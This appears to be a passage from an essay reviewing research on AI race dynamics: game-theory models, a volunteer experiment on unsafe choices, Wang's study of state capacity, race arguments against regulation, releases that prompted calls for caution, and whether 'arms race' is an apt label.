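In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the follower sometimes agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This resembles the bargain behind nuclear non-proliferation, in which most countries give up nuclear weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear technology.

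### Do people behave as the models predict?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas on pairs of volunteers. In each round, players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round.

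Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the 338 players' decisions. The clearest was imitation, with people more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so.

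The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this result was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. The experiment also left out the main feature of the theory, that one player's risks can harm the other. The experiment provides modest evidence that people copy a rival's risky behaviour, but only weak evidence about governments.

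### Perceived rivalry and state-building

For governments themselves, the most direct comparison is Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, a study of the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore. It builds on the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that preparing for war led European rulers to raise taxes and create bureaucracies. Wang asks whether competition over AI has a similar effect, using leaders' statements, strategies and new institutions since 2017. He rates four kinds of state capacity:

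- coercive: directing companies and restricting trade
- extractive: raising money, data and other resources
- delivery: providing research networks, computing and training
- informational: gathering the knowledge that policymakers need.

| Country | How leaders saw the competition | Coercive | Extractive | Delivery | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China threatens its leadership | Very strong | Very strong | Very strong | Strong |
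| Singapore | AI is a matter of national survival | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| France | It could fall behind the United States and China | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Brazil | Little outside pressure; first official link to sovereignty in 2024 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |

Wang concludes that leaders invest more in state capacity when they perceive sharper rivalry. The four countries he studied fit that pattern, but the cause cannot be established from four cases. He chose only countries that had strengthened their capacity, so the study includes no government that did nothing. He also uses official strategies as evidence of both what leaders believed and what they did, and these naturally tend to agree. His rating of American extractive capacity counts Stargate, which is not a public programme.

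Some government documents cite AI releases. The preface to Singapore's 2023 strategy mentions ChatGPT and its release date, and a French government commission in 2024 called the arrival of generative AI in 2022 a turning point. Singapore already had an AI strategy from 2019, so ChatGPT changed its ambitions more than it created them. In 2025 President Macron presented €109 billion of planned investment as France's answer to Stargate, an American investment plan. Responses to other states' investments, rather than to models, can keep a security dilemma going after the original release.

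Some state capacity serves safety, so more of it is not necessarily more dangerous. France created a national institute for evaluating AI in 2025, Brazil planned a centre for algorithmic transparency, and Singapore introduced a testing programme called AI Verify. In a security dilemma, states respond to one another and everyone ends up less safe. Wang's findings therefore support the first part better than the second.

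### Has talk of a race weakened regulation?

Abiri argues that competition has made AI less safe by giving politicians and companies a reason to oppose rules. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states, and supporters said America would lose to China without it. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI complained about state rules and warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

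Abiri sees a similar pattern in Beijing. China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept the security assessments and registration. The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that lenient regulation may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage.

These examples show that people use the race as an argument against regulation, but not how much difference the argument makes. Companies that dislike a rule would oppose it anyway, and the ban on state regulation never became law. A release did not prompt every case, since Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI safety before R1 caused alarm. R1 gave opponents of regulation a new example and probably made strict rules harder to defend in Washington.

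Abiri also doubts that dropping safety rules gives a country a lasting advantage. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead is likely to disappear quickly. This is a good argument against permanently deregulating for a temporary lead. But a few months can matter for hacking, as when members of Project Glasswing used early access to Mythos to repair their software.

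### Releases that led to caution

Several releases have led people to ask for more caution. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems, which more than 30,000 people signed, according to Roussel and colleagues. Developers did not pause, but Britain held the first AI Safety Summit that November. ChatGPT also prompted China's rules on chatbots. Mythos led to official testing and probably to Beijing's proposed controls on AI for writing malicious code. It also gave China another reason to hold talks with Washington.

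The heads of AI companies have changed their position too. According to Abiri, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In September 2026 he called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

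Fudenberg and Koh's own model shows when such restraint could last without government help. Two companies choose how fast to advance, and both face a risk of disaster once the more capable one gets ahead of safety research. Both race if the danger is low, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up if it is high. At intermediate levels either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. The model is about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think it may apply to the United States and China.

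Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a company can build up a large lead in secret before its rival can respond. This seems to contradict the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that more information can raise risk, but the teams in that paper choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies watch each other and can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh's setup is closer to an industry with several major releases a year, and it suggests that unreleased AI models are a greater obstacle to restraint than public ones.

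A measure meant to improve safety can increase hostility. The United States issued its June 2026 order in response to a reported security problem, but the order also cut off allies without warning. In terms of the race model, it may have raised the leader's safety level for a few weeks but increased enmity for much longer.

### Is it a race, and is it an arms race?

The most common objection to the phrase "arms race" is that AI is not a weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars in this field tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. A country can benefit from a rival's better medical software, for example, but not from its missiles. But they accept that the competition could include an arms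 race in military AI. Models that can hack further blur the distinction between civilian and military AI, since the same system can write business software and attack a power grid.

Hatz adds that a comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Governments had been unusually willing to consider such ideas in the years after the first atomic bombs, but that willingness did not last. A shocking AI release might create a similar opportunity, but a proposal that preserved America's lead would probably fail for a similar reason.

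Another objection is that spreading a technology through the economy matters more than inventing it. Jeffrey Ding, who studied China's 2017 AI plan, made this argument in a 2024 book about earlier industrial revolutions. If he is right, being a few months behind at the frontier does a country little harm, and leaders have less reason to take risks to get ahead. China's emphasis on using AI in factories fits this view. The argument applies less well to hacking, because an attacker needs only one copy of a good model, not adoption by thousands of companies. Leaders may also race because they believe being first is decisive, even if economic historians disagree.

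A related weakness of the race models is that most of them end when somebody wins, and AI has had no such moment so far. Without a final prize, a developer has less reason to accept a large risk for a small lead. Those who expect superintelligence reply that the prize is still to come, and that the incentive to take such risks will grow as it approaches.

Critics also worry that calling the competition a race helps to make it one. In the models, presenting a rival's success as a catastrophe amounts to raising enmity, which never makes the race less dangerous. Wang argues from theory for a similar loop, in which governments build up their AI capacity and then see the competition as more important, but he does not measure it. The experiment with volunteers can't settle the question either, because every group played the same game, presented as an AI race.

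The usual reply is that the competition would exist whatever people called it. A government that avoided the word "race" would still have to decide how to respond to the effects of American chip controls and Chinese subsidies. Language probably matters most where leaders have a real choice, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the outcome depends on expectations.
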